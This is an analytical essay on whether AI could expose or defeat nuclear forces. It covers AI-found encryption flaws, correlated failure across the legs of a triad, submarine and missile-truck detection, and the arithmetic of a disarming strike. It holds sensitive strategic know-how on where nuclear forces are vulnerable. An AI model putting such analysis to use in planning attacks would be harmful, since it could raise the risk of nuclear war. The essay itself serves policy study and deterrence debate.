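In a November 1984 test of the Soviet Perimeter system, the signal from a command rocket launched an unarmed intercontinental missile. Soviet designers had considered a version without a human crew, but the leadership rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed.

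Perimeter protected against a strike on the leaders and on ordinary communications, but it worked only if the command rockets survived in their silos and the nuclear missiles had working receivers. A flaw in those receivers could have blocked both ordinary and emergency orders. The sensors could also have been wrong during a communications failure, leaving the bunker crew as the last safeguard.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, argued that the system made war less likely. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if the warning proved true. This argument is reasonable, since the system reduces the pressure to launch on warning. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could do little to deter an American president who didn't know it existed.

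### Encryption and the findings of December 2026

Nuclear forces also need to keep their messages secret and to know that an order is genuine. They rely heavily on encryption for both, so a mathematical weakness in it could affect several legs of the force. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI reported that each had independently found flaws in some of the encryption methods that internet security relies on while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026).

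The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were always there. The companies told the US government about the flaws but are withholding their methods. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

The National Security Agency (NSA) had already acted on the findings on 2 December, when it urged those responsible for the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin 2026). On the same day, however, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat".

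Britain's cyber security agency gave a similar account. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quotes its chief technology officer, who called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use. He expected it to remain a national security matter rather than become a tool for criminals.

No public source connects these weaknesses to nuclear forces. The NSA's advice covers "national security systems", which NSA (2022) defines as networks that hold classified information or are otherwise critical to military and intelligence work. Nuclear command networks presumably fit that definition, but so do many others.

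Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the affected algorithms. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two widely used families of encryption. Yet the NSA suggests a larger version of RSA as a temporary measure for systems that cannot be upgraded yet, which would make little sense if every version were broken. Some nuclear communication links may also use secret keys that couriers deliver in advance, and these might not rely on the affected mathematics.

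A rival that could read a state's military messages might locate both its submarines and its missile trucks, as American codebreakers might have done with Soviet forces. It might also be able to forge orders or warning reports, which could affect silos and bombers too. Submarines and trucks hide in different ways, but that would give little protection if both used the same broken cipher.

Fortunately, two companies found weaknesses and told the government before any known attack. But because they found them separately, a third group might well find the same weaknesses, and Anthropic's statement acknowledges that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. A rival that had already found them would have strong reason to keep quiet.

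Repairs could also take years. The two companies now plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, but a June 2026 executive order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. A new cipher cannot protect messages that a rival has already recorded, and the NSA believes adversaries are collecting encrypted material to read later. Old patrol orders would not show where a submarine is today, but several years of them might reveal its usual routes.

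The switch to post-quantum standards could create a new shared weakness if every network adopted the same replacement. Some of these standards use mathematical structures called lattices. In November 2026 Anthropic published research on lattices. It said the work lowered its long-term confidence in some kinds of lattice but had no practical consequences for today's security. The NSA did not change its recommendation. It might still be sensible to protect a launch order with two ciphers based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both.

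### Twenty-seven programs with some of the same mistakes

Giving each force its own ciphers, sensors and weapons can remove shared parts, but the forces may still fail together if the same attacker is good at defeating all of them. The best evidence on this kind of joint failure comes from computer programming. In the 1970s engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and the system runs every version and accepts the majority's answer. The case for it relied on the assumption that programs written independently would fail independently.

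Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program for a simple missile defence system. The program used radar data to decide whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers gave all the students the same instructions and told them not to discuss the work with one another. They accepted a program only after it had passed 200 randomly generated tests.

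Between May and September 1984 the researchers ran each of the 27 resulting programs on the same million cases and compared the answers with those of another program that they had already tested heavily. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

But the programs' failures were linked. Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as we would expect if they failed independently. In some cases, eight of the 27 failed at once.

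As far as anyone knows, the students had not copied from one another. Knight and Leveson suspected that people working alone still tend to make the same mistakes on a hard problem, such as mishandling unusual values at the edge of a range. When the two researchers asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described it inaccurately. The experiment does have limits, since many of the programmers had only a few months of work experience, and professional teams using different methods might have shared fewer mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers should use extra versions with care and allow for linked errors when estimating reliability, not that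 extra versions were useless.

A nuclear force also differs from a set of programs that vote, because a majority of the programs must be right, while a force with three legs may still be able to retaliate after two fail. But Knight and Leveson chose their test cases at random, and an attacker would look for the cases in which as many legs as possible fail.

### Why difficult cases produce joint failures

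Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA explained mathematically how independent work can lead to linked failures. The model that Eckhardt and Lee (1985) present in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* starts from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ* be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. It is close to zero for an easy input and much higher for a hard one. For any single input, two separately written programs fail independently, so the chance that both fail is *θ*². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

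chance that both fail = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it cannot be negative. Two programs will therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose every program handles 99 inputs out of 100 correctly, but half of the programs fail on the remaining one. Each program then fails 0.5 percent of the time. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0025 percent of the time. Instead, they fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25 percent of the time, which is 100 times as often. A second program is still worth having because it halves the risk of total failure, from 0.5 to 0.25 percent, but it helps far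 less than it would if failures were independent.

### The same calculation for three legs

The model applies to nuclear forces if possible rivals take the place of inputs. Some rivals are harder to withstand than others, and a state does not know which kind it will face. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the rival is ordinary and a 5 percent chance that it is exceptional, perhaps because of better science or better AI. An ordinary rival has a 2 percent chance of defeating each leg, and an exceptional one has a 60 percent chance. Once the kind of rival is fixed, the legs fail independently.

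The chance that any given leg fails is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.049, or 4.9 percent. A planner who assumed the legs fail independently would cube this and get about a 0.012 percent chance that all three fail. The correct figure is 0.95 × 0.02³ + 0.05 × 0.60³, or about 1.1 percent, roughly 90 times higher.

| Number of legs | Chance that all fail, assuming independence | Chance that all fail, allowing for the exceptional rival |
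|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Two | 0.24% | 1.8% |
| Three | 0.012% | 1.1% |

In this example, adding the third leg reduces the chance of total failure by about two-fifths, whereas it would make total failure about 20 times less likely if the legs were independent. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the exceptional rival, which defeats all three legs more than a fifth of the time. A triad's chance of total failure is still less than a quarter of a monad's, so there is a case for having several legs even though their failures are linked.

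The link also affects how much a government should trust its other legs after one fails. If it learns that its submarines have become easy to find, the chance that it faces an exceptional rival rises from 5 percent to about 61 percent, and the chance that each other leg is also defeated rises from 4.9 percent to nearly 38 percent. The usual plan is to load reserve warheads onto the legs that seem to have survived, but those legs deserve less confidence than they did before the failure.

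These inputs are only illustrative, and the results depend heavily on them:

| Chance that the rival is exceptional | Its chance of defeating each leg | Chance that all three fail | Same chance, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 1.1% | 0.012% |
| 1% | 60% | 0.22% | 0.0017% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.04% | 0.0024% |

The true chance is higher than the independent estimate in every row, but it varies by a factor of more than 25, and nobody has a good way to choose between the rows. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that even for software, experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Governments have less test evidence than software engineers, who can run a program a million times, because no government can run even one realistic test of a disarming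 strike against its own forces.

### When different designs help

The students in the experiment worked separately, but they found the same parts hard because they were solving the same problem. Two military services could likewise design two submarines without consulting each other, and the same new sensor might detect both. To make shared weaknesses less likely, designers have to give the systems different problems to solve, so that what is hard for one is easy for another.

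In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the NASA model to programmers who deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own set of hard inputs. If the sets do not overlap, the programs can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The President's Commission on Strategic Forces had a similar aim in 1983, when it wrote that several kinds of force require an attacker "to solve a number of different problems". To see what this would achieve, suppose the example above has three possible specialists instead of one exceptional rival that is good at everything. Each specialist has a 5 percent chance of being the actual rival, and the remaining 85 percent of the time the rival is ordinary. A specialist has a 60 percent chance of defeating its chosen leg and a 2 percent chance of defeating each of the others.

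Each leg still fails 4.9 percent of the time, but the chance that all three fail is now about 0.004 percent. That is roughly a third of what it would be if the failures were independent, and about 1/250 of what it was with the all-round rival. The whole improvement comes from facing a rival that excels against one leg but is ordinary against the others.

Real forces fall somewhere between these cases. Submarines and silos make a fairly good pair because silos do not depend on hiding. Submarines and missile trucks are a weaker pair because the same advances in data analysis might expose both. Bombers and silo missiles may also need the same warning system to escape in time.

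The same principle applies to command and control. A second radio network built by the same contractor with the same software adds little protection against a hidden flaw, while a sealed letter in a submarine's safe adds much more. Writing separate versions of a program has also become cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost was long a major obstacle and that people now use language models to produce many versions. This could help a government vary its warning and communications software, but versions written by one model might well share its mistakes.

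Deliberate variety adds risk as well as expense. Each extra channel for launch orders is another route by which a false order could arrive, and each extra system gives an intruder another place to look. The benefit of variety also depends on rivals being specialists. If the same ability helps a rival against submarines, silos, bombers and communications, the risk moves back towards the 1.1 percent of the first calculation, even when the designs are well separated.

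## Whether a superintelligence could find weaknesses in several forces at once

The linked-failure calculation showed that three legs protect a state much less against a rival that is good at defeating all of them. A state with a superintelligence might be such a rival. The argument that it could expose several forces at about the same time has four premises:

1. Each leg has a weakness that nobody has discovered.
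2. A superintelligence could find it.
3. It could confirm that the weakness is real and usable.
4. It could do this for several legs within a few years, before the defender had time to respond.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats the conclusion that a superintelligence could find weaknesses in several forces at once as a serious possibility. It mentions a "transparent ocean" that would reveal missile submarines, AI that might pinpoint mobile launchers, and "unknown unknowns". According to the paper, superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, so its owner would gain much more than one new weapon. But the paper focuses mainly on how governments should respond and says little about how the discoveries would happen, so the premises need support from elsewhere.

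### Whether every leg has something left to find

There is some historical evidence that trusted weapons have hidden weaknesses. The Navy had deployed Polaris for about three years before it learned of the corroding tape, and its researchers later found several signatures that submarine designers had missed. But past faults don't prove that every leg has another hidden fault now. A rival also can't use a signature unless a sensor can detect it from far enough away.

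Every submerged submarine leaves traces by pushing water aside, warming it and disturbing the earth's magnetic field. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a submarine's reactor may also emit 10¹⁸ neutrinos a second. Neutrinos pass through almost anything, so no shielding can stop them. At 100 kilometres, about eight million would cross each square metre every second.

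Nearly all the neutrinos would pass through a detector. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan contains about 50,000 tons of water because so few neutrinos interact with water. The CIA dismissed this search method in 1972 for that reason. Pimpale is somewhat more hopeful because researchers have since detected reactor neutrinos with a target weighing only three kilograms, but he concedes that the effects that might shrink detectors much further are speculative.

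Most other traces are hard to use because the ocean is noisy. Suppose a submarine changes some property of the sea surface by a hundredth of its usual random variation. Averaging *n* independent measurements divides the random variation by the square root of *n*, so making the signal five times as large as the remaining noise takes (5 × 100)² = 250,000 measurements. At one measurement per second, that takes nearly three days, during which a submarine moving at five knots would travel about 350 nautical miles. A thousand sensors watching the same patch of water could finish in about four minutes.

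A superintelligence could not recover information that the sensors never recorded, but it might build a better model of the ocean. Some of the variation in the sensors' readings may come from waves and currents that such a model could predict and subtract, leaving less noise to average away. A superintelligence might also design sensors cheap enough for a navy to deploy thousands of them.

Silos and bombers at their bases are not hidden, so any undiscovered weakness would have to be in their weapons, warning systems or communications. The rival would therefore need a second kind of discovery, besides a detection breakthrough, to defeat a whole triad.

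### The Los Alamos case for cheap search

Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos make the most direct case that AI could find such weaknesses. They argue that governments organised military research around assumptions that are becoming false, including that trying ten thousand solutions to a hard problem costs too much.

They illustrate this with code-breaking, where they estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new methods in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. A team of six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of roughly a million dollars. If the thousand AI attempts cost $300, each costs 30 cents, so an attempt would be worth making even if it were about three million times less likely to succeed than the team's idea.

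AI agents may also combine ideas from distant fields more easily than people do. Generous and colleagues cite research finding that important discoveries in materials science slowed by more than 50 percent on average when the scientists who knew the relevant concepts were several personal connections apart. A method of finding submarines might need ideas from oceanography, optics and statistics, and one AI system could draw on all three.

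The three also doubt that anyone can forecast the results. From 1994 to 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, predictions would not have reached the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold soon achieved until the 2070s. They write that there is "no theory that tells us what breakthroughs 100,000 AI agents" could make on military problems, and conclude that the United States must run the experiment itself.

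This is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the agents would succeed. Without a theory of what they would find, nobody can rule out that they would find very little. In November 2025 the three said they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they added that a rival would keep one secret. They also had an institutional interest in the answer, since they proposed a large AI computing centre for national laboratories like their own. Pruet had moved to OpenAI by July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

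### Four thousand mathematics problems

Better evidence came in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups of results. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the 372 results either solve open problems or make substantial progress on them, and almost every one came from a single AI agent given a single prompt.

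If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 percent and made no reported progress on more than 3,600. Those failures hardly mattered because each attempt took little computing time, so nobody at OpenAI had to guess in advance which problems were ready to be solved. Most results needed an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

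A military laboratory could likewise give its agents thousands of possible signatures of submarines, missile trucks and command posts to investigate, and accept that most would yield nothing. The 9 percent success rate would not apply, since nobody knows how many of the ideas are physically possible.

Another difference is that people had already written down the mathematics problems. A superintelligence might be much better than the US Navy's researchers at thinking of new phenomena to study, but OpenAI's release did not test that. The encryption flaws announced in December are a closer parallel, because they were unknown weaknesses in systems that people trusted.

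### When a rival no longer has to choose

If AI made it much easier to search for weaknesses, it would weaken one of the Scowcroft Commission's main arguments for the triad, that several legs force a rival to divide its research. Dividing a rival's research protects a state only while that research is scarce. In the earlier example, the rival had three attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success, to use on a monad or spread across a triad. The table shows what would happen if AI let the rival make more attempts.

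| Total attempts | Chance of defeating a monad | Chance of defeating all three legs of a triad | Monad's risk compared with the triad's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% | 271 times |
| 9 | 61.3% | 2.0% | 31 times |
| 30 | 95.8% | 27.6% | 3.5 times |
| 90 | over 99.9% | 87.8% | 1.1 times |

A rival with 90 attempts still splits them equally among the three legs, but 30 attempts are usually enough to defeat a leg. Adding legs then protects the state very little.

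This calculation is too pessimistic if some legs have no fatal weakness. Suppose each leg independently has a 30 percent chance of having one, and unlimited research would find every weakness that exists. The rival would defeat a monad 30 percent of the time and all three legs of a triad 2.7 percent of the time, so the triad would still be about 11 times safer.

Variety protects a state because a rival must choose which leg of the triad to study, and because the leg it studies may have no fatal weakness. A superintelligence may make research easy enough to study every leg at once, but that would remove only the first protection. The triad's value against a superintelligence therefore depends mostly on how likely each leg is to have a fatal weakness, which nobody can measure.

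### Checking a discovery at sea

Generous and colleagues limit their argument about attempts that take little effort to problems whose solutions are easy to check. They count finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles, code-breaking, and designing shaped charges (explosives that focus their force in one direction) among these problems. Code-breaking fits their description well, because multiplying the claimed factors of a large number shows whether they are correct. A computer can also check a formal proof line by line.

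Undersea detection is hard to improve by reasoning alone. A researcher who thinks that submarines leave a certain pattern on the surface has to test this by measuring the water with and without a submarine below, in different seas and weather.

A rival also has no American missile submarine to test a detection method on, and doesn't know where one is. It can practise on its own submarines, and China will have more of them. Horowitz (2026), in *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes a Chinese undersea expansion "designed to undermine American undersea superiority". But a method that finds Chinese submarines might fail against American ones, which have different hulls and reactors and are probably quieter.

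False alarms make checking even harder. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) describes a Chinese study of an AI system that reportedly detects submarines 95 percent of the time, and suggests the claim may be psychological warfare. Even if the figure is right, it means little without the false alarm rate.

Stefanick (2025) notes that American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Suppose ten of them are in an area of 30 million square kilometres, which a searcher divides into 300,000 squares. The searcher's sensor has a 95 percent chance of detecting a submarine when one is present and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the empty squares.

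| Kinds of sensor that must agree | Submarines found, on average | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9.5 | 3,000 |
| Two | 9.0 | 30 |
| Three | 8.6 | 0.3 |

With one sensor, only about one alarm in 300 is real. With three, almost every alarm is real, although the searcher misses one or two submarines. Combining different kinds of data could therefore be very powerful. But the table assumes that the sensors make independent mistakes, and an unusual current might cause errors in several at once. Asia Times reports a similar objection from two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank. They say the Chinese system would need several layers of linked sensors and presumably a lot of data on the signatures of the target vessels.

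Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually limit even an infinitely capable AI. Suppose a detection project needs six years of analysis and design, then four years of building instruments and testing them at sea. If AI eliminated the first six years, the project would still take four, making it only two and a half times as fast.

But some weaknesses are much quicker to check than others:

| Possible weakness | How a rival could check it | Likely time |
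|---|---|---|
| Mathematical flaw in a cipher | On a computer | Hours or days |
| Software flaw in a command system | On a copy, if it has one | Days with a copy; much longer without |
| Trace of submarines in data already collected | Against known past movements | Days to months |
| Trace of missile trucks | On satellite images and its own trucks | Months |
| New trace that needs new instruments at sea | In sea trials | Years |

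The times are rough guesses. Pimpale notes that command systems probably contain many software flaws, but that an attacker who probes the real system risks being noticed, and the defender can then repair the flaw.

Existing ocean data may be the greatest concern. A rival could have years of satellite radar images and seabed recordings, and it might know where certain submarines were soon after they left port. Its agents could test thousands of possible signatures against those records without sending out a ship. This would most closely resemble the search through mathematics problems and would give the defender the least warning.

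### Known signals and new ones

Most current work on using AI to find submarines tries to improve detection by sound, which navies have used for more than a century. For example, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that the US Navy tried AI-powered sonar during a large multinational exercise in the Pacific in the summer of 2026. Better software can pick out fainter sounds, but it still depends on the submarine making them.

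Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined AI, quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He found that only using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses, would improve detection, and only gradually. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Pimpale is much more worried about submarines in general, but he also expects them to keep their advantage if only sonar improves. Warming oceans may also make submarines harder to detect. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming water is shortening the range at which sound reveals a submarine in most of the areas studied.

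Other proposals use better instruments to measure effects that physicists already understand. An article from City St George's, a university in London, describes radar satellites that look for ripples on the sea surface, very sensitive quantum magnetometers, and a technique for using ordinary seabed cables as listening devices.

| Trace | What limits its use |
|---|---|
| Sound | Quieter submarines and background noise |
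| Magnetic disturbance | Weakens with the cube of distance |
| Ripples seen by radar satellite | Fainter when the submarine is deep or slow; hidden by sea ice |
| Laser light reflected from the hull | Works to a depth of about 200 metres; blocked by cloud and ice |
| Neutrinos | Almost none interact with a detector |
| A trace nobody has proposed | Unknown |

Magnetic detection is limited because a submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens quickly with distance. Pimpale mentions a Chinese magnetometer from 2017 that might detect a submarine six kilometres away. At 30 kilometres, the disturbance would be 125 times weaker. City St George's says that quantum magnetometers could in theory detect a steel hull tens of kilometres away, especially if swarms of drones carried them. Even that range would mainly help a searcher who already knew roughly where to look.

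Analysts disagree about how much these limits matter. In Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), Bruce Jones and David Victor argue that, for now, the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their main point as a limit on AI-driven "kill webs", networks of devices that would find and attack targets together. Jones told Newsweek that physics limits "how far, how fast, and how much" anyone can communicate with a distant underwater drone (O'Connor, *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, 2026). Such drones rely mainly on sound, which travels through seawater at only about 1,500 metres a second, so a message takes about 100 seconds to reach a drone 150 kilometres away.

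Seawater absorbs radio waves, which is a strong objection to a swarm of underwater drones that must constantly share what they hear. The objection is weaker against satellites, or against seabed cables that already carry data to shore. It may also weaken over time, because new technology could change which signals a searcher depends on, though not how seawater absorbs radio waves.

Pimpale argues in his AI Frontiers article that cost, rather than physics, has protected nuclear forces. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military equipment to about a tenth by the mid-2030s, because much of that cost is engineering, testing and paperwork. He is more cautious in his longer essay, where he acknowledges "hard physical limits" on several sensors and says that none would be decisive alone. If physical limits keep each sensor from being decisive, making them all cheaper helps only as far as their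 data can be combined. The table of false alarms relies on combining data in this way, because it assumes the sensors are independent.

In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues go further than Pimpale and warn that keeping missile submarines hidden may become impossible. Sanchez's more recent study gives better reason to doubt this for the technologies he examined. Neither study can settle whether submarines could be found by a trace that nobody has proposed. The best evidence on that question is the record of past surprises, which is too thin to give a probability.

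### Which forces one advance would expose together

The same progress in data analysis could affect several kinds of force even if their signatures differ. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) argues that AI can now track targets that used to survive by moving or hiding, including submarines, aircraft, many missiles and groups of leaders. It does this by combining data from satellites, drones, computer vision and hacked phones.

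He compares this to the phone apps that car insurers use to track where and how fast customers drive, in return for a discount. Over time, the insurer can tell from the pattern whether a parent or a teenager is at the wheel. In the same way, an intelligence agency might learn how a missile unit normally behaves and notice when it is about to move.

The comparison works much better for trucks than for submarines. A missile truck uses roads, needs fuel and has a crew who may carry phones, so it leaves data in many places. A submarine leaves similar data in port, from deliveries to the movements of its crew's families, but almost none once it dives. Combining that data might reveal when the submarine left and which way it headed, but the rival would still need a sensor that works through water to follow it.

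| Force | What better data analysis might reveal | How much protection remains |
|---|---|---|
| Missile trucks in the field | Their current positions | Very little |
| Submarines at sea | Departure times and a smaller search area | Most of it, unless sensors also improve |
| Bombers or fighters dispersed to other airfields | Which airfields they are using | Some, if they can take off on warning |
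| Silos, some of them empty | Which ones hold missiles | The strength of the silo |
| Silos that all hold missiles | Nothing important | All of it |

The danger from one advance therefore depends on which forces a state has. Russia and China each have missile trucks and submarines, so a breakthrough in data analysis could weaken two of their forces at once. China might also lose any protection it gets from empty silos. The same breakthrough could affect both submarines and dispersed bombers in the American force.

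Pimpale thinks one group of radar satellites could find both trucks and submarines. His claim is stronger for trucks, which are large metal objects in the open. In his longer essay, he says that a constellation able to follow trucks across a country could be built without any AI advantage, and that the United States plans to start launching one in 2028. To find submarines, the satellites would have to detect their wakes, which are clearest when a boat is moving fast or near the surface. He considers this a greater threat to Russian and Chinese boats, many of which patrol in shallower home waters, than to American ones.

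### Several discoveries within a few years

Even if all these weaknesses exist, the rival has to turn its discoveries into working systems before the defender responds. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI could build a system for finding submarines in two to four years. New submarines would take at least five to seven years, even if AI did most of the design, so the defender could be exposed for several years.

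Recent drone programs suggest that two to four years is optimistic. O'Connor reports that Boeing's Orca, a very large underwater drone, is about five years late, and that another American drone, the Manta Ray, may not be ready for a decade. AI could avoid some of the mistakes behind such delays. But Pimpale himself sees mass production as the biggest uncertainty, because much manufacturing knowledge is not written down for an AI system to learn. OpenAI's results in mathematics suggest that research could speed up sooner than he assumed, while manufacturing remains slow.

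On the other hand, a rival might not need a separate discovery for every leg. Pimpale points out that Russia and China normally keep their missile trucks in garrisons at known locations. In a surprise attack, submarines at sea would be the main nuclear weapons the attacker still had to find, so it would need one detection breakthrough and a way to strike the other forces before they could respond. If the defender had already sent its trucks into the field, the attacker would have to find those as well.

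The argument also depends on one side having a large lead in AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a small lead would be enough to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. They think the leading state might have to be many steps ahead, and that rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing its AI models or sabotaging its data centres. Two companies found the encryption flaws independently, which gives some support to this view. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI might improve itself so quickly that a large gap opens, but they expect this would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

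If the gap is small, the defender can run the same search on its own forces and confirm what it finds more easily. The US Navy knows where its submarines are, can put instruments on them and can order them to repeat a manoeuvre as often as researchers need. A rival testing the same idea would first have to find one of those submarines.

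## From finding weaknesses to a successful disarming strike

Even if a rival used a superintelligence to find real weaknesses in every leg of a state's nuclear force, to disarm the state it would still need sensors in the right places, enough weapons to hit everything the sensors find, a way to make those weapons arrive at almost the same time, and enough confidence in the plan to start a nuclear war.

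### What the attacker still has to do

Finding a submarine once is much easier than following it. Pimpale expects satellites to detect submarines occasionally, but he thinks only underwater drones could keep track of them. To cover whole oceans, a navy would have to put some sensors in waters its rival patrols. Winter-Levy points out that the rival could sabotage them there.

The number of warheads an attacker needs depends heavily on how recently it saw each submarine. Suppose a submarine moves at five knots, a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and its warhead destroys any submarine within five kilometres. If the attacker knows the submarine's position at launch, one warhead is enough, because the submarine can move only 4.6 kilometres before it lands. If the last sighting was two hours before launch, the submarine could be anywhere within about 23 kilometres of that position, and covering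 the area would take more than 20 warheads. Destroying ten such submarines would take more than 200. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, notes that this would constrain China, with its smaller arsenal, much more than the United States.

The attacker's weapons also have to arrive within minutes of one another, or the first explosions will warn the crews whose weapons are still intact. An attack on command and control could make the timing easier. Both Winter-Levy and the essay suggest it might delay retaliation, giving the attacker time to hunt for whatever it had missed. But doing this by cyberattack would probably require lasting access to the defender's networks, which the defender might notice, and the attacker could test its software only on an imperfect model of those networks.

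A leader also has to believe the plan will work. Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked 80,000 Hours to imagine someone telling the president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might reasonably ask how anyone could be sure the system had identified every decoy. A superintelligence might argue its case better than human advisers, but it would have no record of past disarming strikes to cite.

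### Thirty warheads out of a thousand

Even a very effective attack may leave a state able to retaliate. Take a state with 1,000 warheads, and suppose an attacker destroys almost all of each leg:

| Leg | Warheads before the attack | Share destroyed | Warheads that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 99% | 4 |
| Submarines at sea | 500 | 95% | 25 |
| Aircraft | 100 | 99% | 1 |
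| Total | 1,000 | 97% | 30 |

Even if all three legs turned out to be badly exposed, a state might still have 30 warheads left. Some might fail or never receive a launch order, but the rest could kill millions of people. The earlier calculations treated each leg as either safe or lost. Most real weaknesses would probably be partial, so a state could have a weakness in every leg without losing them all.

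In this example, 25 of the 30 surviving warheads are on submarines. If the attacker destroyed 99 percent of that leg as well, only ten warheads would survive. Destroying the last few percent of the submarine warheads would therefore help the attacker more than any further improvement against missiles or aircraft.

The figure of 30 is an average, and it doesn't show whether the attacker's mistakes are independent of one another. Suppose the state has five submarines with 100 warheads each, 400 missiles with one each, and 20 aircraft with five each. If the attacker succeeds or fails independently against each of them, it has only about a 1 percent chance of destroying everything.

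But the attacker's mistakes could be linked. Its submarine-tracking system might have a 95 percent chance of working perfectly and a 5 percent chance of being wrong about every boat, and its methods against the other legs might also either work completely or fail completely. The average number of survivors is still 30, but the attacker now has a 93 percent chance of destroying everything and a 7 percent chance of facing at least 100 warheads.

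Common-cause failure can affect the attacker's plan as well as the defender's forces. A leader told that an attack would destroy 97 percent of the enemy's warheads on average still would not know how likely it is to destroy them all. That likelihood depends on whether the attacker's errors are linked, which is hard to establish without a full rehearsal.

### Why small arsenals have less margin

A small nuclear power could lose the same share of its force and have almost nothing left. The next table applies the 3 percent survival rate to arsenals of different sizes. Like the earlier example of China's silos, it assumes that the attacker is the United States and that its interceptors can engage 11 of the surviving warheads.

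| Warheads before the attack | Average number that survive | Number the interceptors cannot engage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 19 |
| 600 | 18 | 7 |
| 300 | 9 | 0 |
| 50 | 1 or 2 | 0 |

Some of the warheads that the interceptors engage would get through, so even the state with 300 warheads would keep some ability to retaliate. But its rival would have much more reason to hope for success. To leave only one warhead on average, an attacker must destroy 99.9 percent of a force of 1,000 but only 98 percent of a force of 50. Averages are also a poor guide for a country like Britain, because the warheads on its one patrolling submarine will survive or be lost together.

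Analysts disagree about how much it matters whether 30 warheads survive or 300. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academic writers think the exact number hardly matters once a state can retaliate with terrible force, but that American policy has long followed "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, the ability to partly disarm a rival may still be worth having, because it makes threats to escalate more credible. Exposed forces could therefore weaken a state's position in a crisis even if nobody attacked them.

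### The case that deterrence would hold

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, both because finding and destroying a state's entire nuclear force at once is difficult and because defenders would respond. Many countermeasures are cheap and simple, and they don't require AI as good as a rival's. A state can hang netting over roads, jam sensors or drive its missile trucks faster. Doubling a truck's speed makes the area it could have reached since it was last seen up to four times as large.

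They also doubt that leaders would use such an advantage. For several years after 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy thinks American leaders feared the public's reaction and did not want to start another war. Governments also adopt new technology slowly, especially when they would have to train people to carry out thousands of steps without a mistake.

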